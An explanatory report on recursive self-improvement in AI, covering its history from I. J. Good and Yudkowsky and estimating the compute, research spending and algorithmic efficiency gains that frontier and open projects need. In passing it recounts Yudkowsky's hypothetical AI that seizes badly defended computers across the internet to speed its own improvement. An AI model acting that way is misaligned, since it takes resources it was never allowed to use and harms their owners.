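# Computing power for recursive self-improvement in AI, and whether open collaboration can supply it

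## What is recursive self-improvement, and what does it need?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems improve their successors, so that each gain helps produce the next. For instance, a model that writes better training software helps make a stronger model, which then writes even better training software. The idea predates any machine that could carry it out. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, describes AI agents that build their own successors as a public milestone for every leading American laboratory.

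Recursive self-improvement takes a great deal of compute, or computing power used over time. Laboratories use it to test ideas, train models and run the finished models. Some researchers expect chips to determine how fast self-improvement goes. Others think good ideas are scarcer, and that better software could get much more out of existing chips. Which view is right affects who can take part, because chips are expensive and a published idea costs almost nothing to copy.

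### From Good to Yudkowsky

The British mathematician I. J. Good made an early version of the argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he gave the argument the form that later writers repeat. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, still starts from that passage. In this short form, the argument doesn't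 specify how much work designing the next machine would take or what resources that work would use.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes a "seed" AI whose designers build it to improve itself. He thought it would most likely improve very quickly, and wanted safety work to assume that its ascent would take weeks or hours.

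In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued the case at length in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He used "recursive self-improvement" narrowly, for an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms. He compared the process to owning a bond. The total received grows in a straight line if the owner spends the interest each year, but compounds if the owner uses it to buy more bonds. Yudkowsky expected something similar, though much less smooth, once an AI's thinking produced better ways of thinking. He also thought the improvement could end quickly. A compiler (a program that translates code into a form that machines can run) might rewrite itself, gain perhaps 50% in speed, and never improve again. He thought the process would either stall or accelerate sharply, and that steady progress in between was improbable.

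Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools to help it build better ones. The team showed the public the mouse and hypertext in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it dramatically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community over time rather than from one group with a head start. Yudkowsky answered that inventing tools does not change the inventor's brain, whereas an AI could change the algorithms it thinks with.

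Neither man treated hardware as the main factor. Yudkowsky listed computing power among the things that determine how fast an AI improves, and he imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements, until it seized badly defended computers across the internet. But he also guessed that a well-designed mind of roughly human ability might fit on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, though he said he had "no real numbers behind it". Yampolskiy (2015) paid more attention to hardware as a constraint, analysing how limits on computation restrict self-improvement in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

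The loop Yudkowsky described needed mostly thought, but self-improvement with today's AI systems also needs a data centre. A large language model helps write the software and prepare the data that a laboratory uses to train its successor, rather than editing its own parameters directly. Each full turn of the loop therefore includes a training run, which Forethought put at about three months in 2025.

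### Four meanings that people confuse

Some writers use RSI for any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues report that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. To clear up the confusion, Cunningham and colleagues define four narrower terms.

A *feedback loop* exists when a system's output later becomes one of its inputs. Most technologies have one. For example, engineers use computers to design computers. AI has also had feedback loops for a long time, so the presence of one is little evidence of recursive self-improvement.

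*R&D automatability* means that AI can make technical improvements on its own that are at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. A model that matched a good researcher but needed computing that cost ten times the researcher's salary would not qualify. R&D can be automatable while humans are still doing it, since regulation or slow adoption could delay their replacement for years.

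*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems can keep speeding up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. A laboratory with the same number of people and the same chips every year would meet the definition if its progress kept getting faster because its models kept getting better.

In economists' strict sense, an *intelligence explosion* is a rise in capability that reaches infinity in finite time, which is possible in a mathematical model but not in a physical machine. Forethought uses the term more loosely, and closer to common usage, for AI progress that becomes very fast because AI is driving it. It distinguishes three feedback loops that could be responsible, in which AI improves software, improves chip designs, or uses robots to build more chips. A software-only intelligence explosion would come from the first loop alone, on a fixed stock of hardware.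 It could be the most sudden kind, since training a model takes months and building a chip factory takes years.

Machines that can design machines do not necessarily lead to the explosion that Good inferred. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that each doubling of software efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. The first doubling takes a month. If each later doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, the second takes a month and a half and the third two and a quarter months, so progress slows down. If each takes only one and a half times as much work, the second takes about three weeks and the third about two and a half, so progress speeds up. Even when research is fully automated, whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

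Bottlenecks are the other reason. Ten times as many researchers sharing the same number of trial runs will not learn ten times as much. Cunningham and colleagues add that an acceleration may not last, because some kinds of improvement soon reach a limit: if the low-level code that drives a chip already reaches 50% of the possible speed, no programmer can more than double it. Their rough estimate, from September 2026, is that the loops are getting stronger but are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. So far that matches neither of Yudkowsky's two outcomes, although his prediction was about a loop without people, which nobody has run yet.

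### One turn of the loop

Hyperdimensional describes the research involved in recursive self-improvement as mostly a grind for small gains, in which staff design experiments, write code, run the experiments and read the results. The table shows how one such gain, a new rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, gets from the first idea to the next model.

| Step | What happens | Input |
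|---|---|---|
| Idea | A researcher, human or AI, thinks of the new rule | Labour: a person's time, or inference compute |
| Code | A programmer or an AI agent writes the rule into the training software | Labour, as above |
| Trial run | The laboratory trains small models with the old rule and the new one | Experimental compute, and some data |
| Result | Someone compares the models and drops the rule, tests it at a larger size or adopts it | Labour, and judgement about what to try next |
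| Full training run | The laboratory trains a large model with every change it has adopted | Training compute, and a great deal of data |
| New model | The laboratory sets copies of the new model to work on the next idea | Inference compute |

Three of the inputs are compute used for different purposes. *Experimental compute* is used for trial runs that test ideas but don't produce a released model. *Training compute* is used for the final run that produces the released model. *Inference compute* is used to run a finished model, whether it is answering a customer or working as a researcher. Most ideas fail, so the first four steps repeat many times for each pass through the fifth. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates for several developers in which experiments use far more compute than final training runs.

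When all researchers were people, laboratories budgeted for labour and compute separately. AI systems that do research need the same hardware as the experiments they propose, so the more compute a laboratory uses to run them, the less it has left to test their ideas. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

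AI research still needs human labour. According to Hyperdimensional, in early 2026 models wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories, but they were less reliable at experiments that ran for several days and often failed to produce interesting hypotheses. The essay adds that if compute stays scarce, deciding which line of research gets it may also be hard to hand over to models, because inside a company that decision is partly political.

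Models can generate some data and laboratories can buy more, but recordings of people doing physical work, which a general-purpose robot might need, have to be made in the physical world. Economists disagree about whether a shortage of good data would stop recursive self-improvement, and laboratories publish almost nothing about what they spend on data.

### Units for hardware and for ideas

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, does roughly 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP/s at the precision common in training. Because laboratories own many kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. A chip 2.5 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5. The conversion covers only arithmetic speed, so a thousand H100s wired together in one building count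 the same as a thousand scattered across spare bedrooms, even though they are not equally good for training a model.

Progress in ideas can also be measured, using *algorithmic efficiency*, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the compute needed halves, efficiency doubles. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700.

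If the original GPT-2 run used 10^21 FLOP, a round figure, one H100 would need between eleven and twelve days to repeat it at full speed, which real training never quite reaches. With the methods of 2026, the same chip would need about 24 minutes. For this one task, seven years of ideas gave the same speedup as adding 699 chips. The comparison overstates the value of ideas somewhat, because GPT-2 is a small and old target and some methods help large models much more than small ones. It shows that better methods can substitute for hardware, but it leaves out the hardware people used to find those methods.

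### What open projects can contribute

Open collaboration takes several forms, which contribute different things to the loop. The oldest is published research. A paper or released code makes an idea available to everyone, and a group that reads it can skip the failed trials that led to the idea.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A university or a hobbyist can run it as a researcher for self-improvement work and pay only for the inference compute. The download does not usually include the training data and code. Developers of fully open models publish these too, as the Allen Institute for AI does with its OLMo models. This makes fully open models much more useful for experiments, because another group can repeat the training, change one step and see what difference it made.

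The remaining forms supply machines. Volunteers can donate time on their own computers, as they have for years to Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, or organisations can pool their own clusters. Using such a pool to train one model over the internet is called decentralised training. It is difficult because ordinary connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Publicly funded computers, such as national supercomputers, avoid that problem because their chips are in one place, but many sciences share them, and a committee usually allocates the time in limited portions.

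Hanson's argument about Engelbart also bears on open collaboration. If progress in AI consists mainly of thousands of small insights from a large community, then an open community is a likely source of it, and a shortage of chips might matter little. But if each insight has to be tested with a lot of compute before anyone can trust it, the same community could have many ideas and no way to tell which ones work. So the first question is which input is scarcest: compute for experiments, compute for training, compute to run AI researchers, data, or the skill to choose the right experiment. The second is whether open projects can supply enough of it for self-improvement.

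## How much computing power does frontier AI research use?

At the end of 2025, each of the five leading AI developers was using the equivalent of 600,000 to 1.7 million H100 chips, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, money and data behind AI. Epoch AI based these estimates on electricity figures that the companies disclosed, financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres.

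| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use AI chips for other products, and Google rents many out. Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts of electric power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years, faster than its electricity use, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

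Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026.

Much of this money pays for serving customers rather than for research. The chips that train a model can also run it for users, so each laboratory has to divide its chips between the two. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference for its products, so serving customers took roughly a quarter of the total. These figures come from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, when the last quarter of the year was still a projection. The reports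 gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI's accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion, which brought the total for research and development to $5 billion.

Epoch AI estimated that by 2025 OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between research and serving customers. It estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and $2.7 billion on inference that year, so 40% went to serving customers. If that share was still 40 to 50% in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 to $6 billion on research compute that quarter, at least as much as OpenAI did in all of 2024.

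### Final runs and the work before them

Final training runs take a small part of the research budget. Epoch AI's central estimate is that OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final runs for the models it released in the year to March 2025, or roughly 10% of its spending on research compute. The largest of these runs was for GPT-4.5, which probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The estimate for that run is loose, since multiplying the low figures gives $130 million and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion.

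Final training runs also appear to account for a minority of research compute spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. They estimated the FLOP used to train each released model, converted it to chip-hours by assuming a level of utilisation (the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves), and multiplied by a rental price. MiniMax's figure is uncertain because about 40% of its total for final runs comes from one model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

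These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments usually waste more chip time than final training runs, because jobs fail, chips wait between runs and researchers stop to debug. If OpenAI's other research work achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the 9.6% of spending that went to those runs would have bought about 17.5% of the FLOP.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the H100 hours used for the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 models, so the split between final training runs and development doesn't have to be inferred from company accounts. The final runs for all the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions took 1.49 million chip-hours. Development took another 6.85 million, or 82.2% of the total. The total is equivalent to about 950 H100s running for a year. It excludes 4.9 million hours that the team used to generate training data on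 a different kind of chip at Frontier, a publicly funded American supercomputer.

Morrison and colleagues also broke the hours down by stage. In pretraining, where a model learns from a huge body of text, development took 68.5% of the compute, because the final runs were so large. It took more than 91% in every later stage, with a high of 97.5% in the stage where the team tried out different mixtures of data. Each stage has its own settings to choose, so OLMo 3 needed at least six rounds of experiments, where a model with only a pretraining stage would need one. Morrison and colleagues put development at about half of the compute for the institute's earlier models.

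*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) found an even more lopsided split for Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Its final training took less than 4% of the project's compute, and failed experiments took only 10%. Most of the compute went to development work that worked as intended but did not itself produce the released model. For BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, the final run took 31% of the compute, though that figure covers only one cluster.

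Final runs in these projects took from less than 4% of the compute to about half, with the Allen Institute's earlier models at the high end. Most of the recent figures lie between 10% and 23%. The remainder includes compute for generating data and training models that a company never releases, so not all of it is experimental compute in the strict sense.

Whether a follower can skip this work matters a great deal for an open project. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can read their papers, train on their models' outputs or learn from them that something is possible. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that idea, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Z.ai's share doesn't fit it, and neither does OLMo 3's, since its developers had plenty of published work to draw on and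 still used more than four-fifths of their compute on development. Some of that was probably by choice, because the Allen Institute researches training methods as well as building models. The evidence so far gives open projects little reason to budget only for the final run.

### AI researchers compete with experiments for chips

In these estimates, nearly all the researchers were people. That is changing quickly at OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July 2026 announcement of a new family of models, reported hundredfold growth in the share of research compute that goes to internal coding inference, which means running AI models that write code for OpenAI's own staff.

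OpenAI didn't give the share itself, but a share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. If it began at 0.1%, it had reached 10% by July. If OpenAI's total research compute also grew over those months, the amount of compute involved grew more than 100-fold. AI agents' use of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes) within the company grew only about 22-fold. This may be because staff moved to larger models, which need more compute for each token, but the two figures may also cover different activities. OpenAI cautioned that neither figure measures research progress.

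Growth like this matters for recursive self-improvement because coding models use the same chips as experiments. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips for research. If coding models use 0.1% of them, experiments and training lose 100 chips, which is negligible. If coding models use 10%, the loss is 10,000 chips, and the models are worthwhile only if they make the remaining 90,000 more productive. The share can't grow another hundredfold from there, so any further large increase has to take chips from experiments, training runs or serving customers, unless the laboratory obtains more.

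OpenAI's later report *Research acceleration* (2026) found that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. A member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. The agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and their total had passed the human total only in June.

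People with agents also seem to want more experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown. That month, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, one of its new models, for security reasons. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers quickly moved most of those chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline. That is what one would expect if useful experiments were waiting for chips, although it doesn't show how valuable those experiments were.

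Cunningham and colleagues say one of the biggest unknowns in the economics of recursive self-improvement is how research spending is divided between people, data, experiments and AI researchers. The 100-fold figure shows the direction of one part of that spending, but not its size.

### The hardware

The arithmetic happens on AI accelerators, chips designed to do very large numbers of multiplications at once. The main examples in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) are Nvidia's Hopper (which includes the H100) and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. One company in Taiwan makes almost all of these chips, and each costs tens of thousands of dollars.

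A chip also needs fast memory. To produce one token with an ordinary language model, it has to read all the model's parameters from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so it takes about 21 thousandths of a second to read a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each. That limits a single conversation to fewer than 50 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Operators get around this partly by using each read to answer many requests. Memory speed limits pretraining much less, because the chip processes many thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters.

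Memory is often the limit when a laboratory runs AI systems as researchers, and arithmetic is often the limit when it trains them. All AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory speed of 70 million terabytes a second, according to Epoch AI, and the total grows about 4.1-fold a year. AI chips used over 90% of the world's output of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and prices jumped early in 2026.

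Some training has the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a question and the training software strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Morrison and colleagues report that the reasoning versions of OLMo 3 wrote answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens, and that the chips that adjusted the parameters sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for those answers. In this kind of training, an H100-equivalent delivers much less than its rated speed.

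No single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time, so thousands work together and constantly exchange results, which requires fast links. Nvidia sells its GB200 and GB300 chips in racks that connect 72 of them, and Epoch AI estimates that these two types provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing speed at the end of 2025. More cables connect the racks to each other, and all these links are far faster than an ordinary internet connection.

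A data centre draws about twice the rated power of the chips inside it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, because the other equipment in the servers, the network and the building also uses electricity. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, used 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. In September 2024 the largest data centre had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s, and Epoch AI found that this record had doubled every seven months since.

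### The world's stock of AI chips

By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI figures in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. This total counts chips delivered by five large designers, and some of those chips may not have been running yet. It also includes retired chips, though Epoch AI thinks this makes little difference because most of the stock is less than two years old.

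The five developers in the table above were using about 6 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 40% of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute. The other 60% or so of the total served other AI companies, cloud customers and older uses such as choosing what people see on social media. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs.

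Epoch AI calculates that the total stock of computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. The amount that chip makers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, which Epoch AI gives as a doubling every nine months. If additions keep growing at this slower pace, growth in the total stock will eventually slow to match.

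Extending the figures to the end of 2026 gives a rough idea of the present stock. The total tripled in 2025, from about 5 million to 15 million. If companies added 2.5 times as many in 2026 as the 10 million they added in 2025, the stock would reach about 40 million. If the stock itself grew 3.3-fold, it would reach about 50 million. The electricity figures are at least compatible with this range. The chips sold by January would draw over 10 gigawatts by themselves, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that by July AI compute was using tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's usage.

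### What one research programme would need

These totals cover many models and products. An estimate of what a single research programme might need can start with a final training run of 10^26 FLOP, a reasonable size for a leading model. The largest run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26.

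An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s at peak. At 40% utilisation it manages 4 × 10^14, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so in 100 days it does

4 × 10^14 × 86,400 × 100 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

Dividing 10^26 by that number gives about 29,000 H100s for a run of 100 days.

If the final run is a tenth of the programme's research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the programme needs 10^27 FLOP. One H100 does about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at the same utilisation, so the programme would need about 79,000 of them for a year. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $1.4 billion. At New Carlisle's ratios, the same capacity would cost about $4 billion to buy and would draw about 125 megawatts.

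The result is sensitive to all of these assumptions. Each row of the next table changes one and holds the others fixed.

| Assumption changed | H100s for a year | Rental cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79,000 | $1.4 billion |
| Final run takes 22.6% of research compute, as at MiniMax | 35,000 | $0.6 billion |
| Final run takes 4%, about the upper limit for Moshi | 198,000 | $3.5 billion |
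| Utilisation is 20% throughout | 159,000 | $2.8 billion |
| Final run is 10^25 FLOP | 7,900 | $0.14 billion |
| Final run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 396,000 | $6.9 billion |

The final run's one-tenth share can be measured in chip-hours or in FLOP. OpenAI's 10% was a share of spending, which is roughly a share of chip-hours. Measured that way, the estimate of 79,000 H100s holds even if experiments use their chips inefficiently, though the programme then does fewer than 10^27 FLOP. If the final run is instead a tenth of the FLOP, and experiments run at 20% utilisation, the programme needs about 151,000 H100s.

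Even the larger of those numbers, 79,000 H100s, is small compared with what the leading laboratories have. Half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could have run eleven programmes of that size at once, and one such programme would have used about half of one percent of the world's stock. However, 79,000 H100s is more than 80 times the 950 H100s' worth of computing that went into OLMo 3.

The example so far excludes the cost of running AI models to help with the research. Suppose the programme employs 500 people who each use $600 of inference a day, OpenAI's median in August 2026, for 250 working days. That adds $75 million, or the rent of about 4,300 more H100s, and raises the total by only 5%. If each person used $7,000 a day, it would add $875 million, or about 50,000 H100s. The true average probably lies between the two, because a few heavy users pull it above the median. Both figures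 overstate the cost to a laboratory that runs its own models, because the prices it charges outsiders include a profit. A project would pay the full price if it rented models from a company, but only for the chips if it ran an open-weight model.

Neither sum is likely to stay accurate for long. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. Four more doublings would raise the median from $600 to $9,600 a day and the bill for 500 people to $1.2 billion a year, nearly the cost of all the training and experiments in the original example.

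## How much progress comes from better algorithms, and what does finding them cost?

The 79,000 H100s in the last example would be enough to make one leading model with the methods of 2026. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold in a year, the final training run would shrink from 10^26 FLOP to about 1.7 × 10^25, and finishing it in 100 days would take 4,800 H100s instead of 29,000. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about twofold to 60-fold, largely because they measure different things.

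### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

To measure how much a new training method improves on an old one, researchers usually train a series of models of increasing size with the old method and draw a curve, called a scaling law, that shows how performance improves with compute. Then they train a model with the new method and use the curve to estimate how much compute the old method would have needed to do equally well. If the new model took 10^24 FLOP and the old method would have needed 4 × 10^24, the new method has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 4. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* applies this measure to individual improvements, using a version of GPT-2 shrunk to 165 million parameters.

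Performance in these comparisons usually means *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, which makes it easy to plot, but it doesn't directly measure what people want from a model. Benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) come closer, but models soon answer nearly every question correctly, so a test that worked in 2021 can no longer rank the models of 2025.

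Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α says how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because the benchmarks overlap in which models took them, 1,324 scores were enough to estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year. One number can't describe a model completely, of course. Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that uses images.

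### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), gives the estimate that most later work starts from. They compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the training compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, which people usually round to three. The 700-fold gain since 2019 in matching GPT-2 works out to a slightly slower 2.5-fold a year.

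Both figures leave out most of what laboratories now do after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. *What's going on with AI progress and trends as of 5/2025* (2025) guessed that overall progress was about 4.5-fold a year with that work included, and that the gain measured by loss alone had probably fallen somewhat below threefold. Ho and colleagues estimated about sixfold using their combined benchmark scale. In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers, raised the figure to about tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He counts better training data as well as better algorithms, so he calls the total software progress.

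The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Unlike the other estimates, these figures measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after somebody has first reached it. This may be faster than progress at the frontier, since followers can learn from the leader's papers and outputs.

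| Estimate | What stays constant | Yearly fall in training compute | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Accuracy in predicting text | About 3× | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Capability on many benchmarks | About 6× | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Capability, with better data counted | About 10× | 2 years |
| MIRI, December 2025, median | Score on one index, cheapest model to reach it | 16× | 1.7 years |
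| MIRI, December 2025, weighted mean | As above | 57× | 1.1 years |

The last column matters most to an open project. A hundredfold fall in the computing power needed would cut the 29,000 H100s for the final run to 290. How far a project with a modest cluster trails the leaders depends on whether that fall takes four years or one. The leaders would have moved on by then, so the project would be matching an old model.

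MIRI combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), it picked out the models that had set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell 8.6-fold a year at level 20, 210-fold at level 25 and about 30,000-fold at level 45, where the six record-setting models all appeared within seven months of 2025. The median across levels is 16-fold. The 57-fold figure is an average in which the author gave each level a subjective weight, and it would be about 25-fold without level 45.

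Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, objected in the comments on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. He thought their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so almost any later model would look like a great advance on them. The author reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted figure fell to 44-fold, and Shah accepted that this part of his objection was wrong.

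His other objections still hold. The method is unreliable because its results range from about 1-fold to more than 19,000-fold, depending on choices that should matter little. Later models are also more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or trained on the questions. And newer reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so some of the compute has moved from training to inference and is not included in a count of training compute. Even so, Shah agreed that threefold is too low for catching up. He forecast that within a year somebody would match a strong DeepSeek model of September 2025 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, down nearly 13-fold from 3.8 × 10^24. That is not far from the 20-fold fall the author expected, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. For followers, 10- to 20-fold seems a fair estimate, but the uncertainty is large in both directions.

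### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Outsiders have to guess how much compute the leading laboratories use in training, which weakens every estimate of progress at the frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed some of this information on 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Over 100 days, a run of that size would use at most about 2.5% of the compute that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

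The limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded the limit. The disclosure therefore doesn't show that the best model of 2026 stayed within it.

Kaplan's figures also show that models can improve with little change in pretraining loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the product of that very expensive run in 2024 and 2025, had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Reinforcement learning made much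 of the difference. But it also uses compute, so these comparisons measure the combined effect of a new method and the compute spent on it.

Loss has since begun to improve quickly too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. A laboratory can lower its loss with better algorithms or with more compute. Without knowing how much compute OpenAI used to train each model, outsiders can't tell how much of the acceleration came from better algorithms.

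Kaplan gives algorithms most of the credit, but in the same post he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. These claims are consistent because the first is about the compute in a single final run and the second is about all the compute a laboratory uses. Suppose a laboratory has 10^27 FLOP a year for research. It uses 10^26 on its final run and 9 × 10^26 on everything else, mostly experiments, and the experiments turn up changes that make training six times as efficient. Next year's final run, again 10^26 FLOP, produces a much better model. Training compute hasn't grown, so algorithms account for the whole improvement, but finding them took most of the other 9 × 10^26 FLOP. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) makes the general point that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work.

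The share of progress that comes from algorithms depends on which estimate of efficiency growth one uses. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold, algorithms contribute slightly less than half of the combined growth, measured in doublings. They contribute 56% if efficiency grows sixfold and 62% if it grows tenfold. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of around 60% or 80%. The share would be close to 100% at a company whose final training runs had stopped growing.

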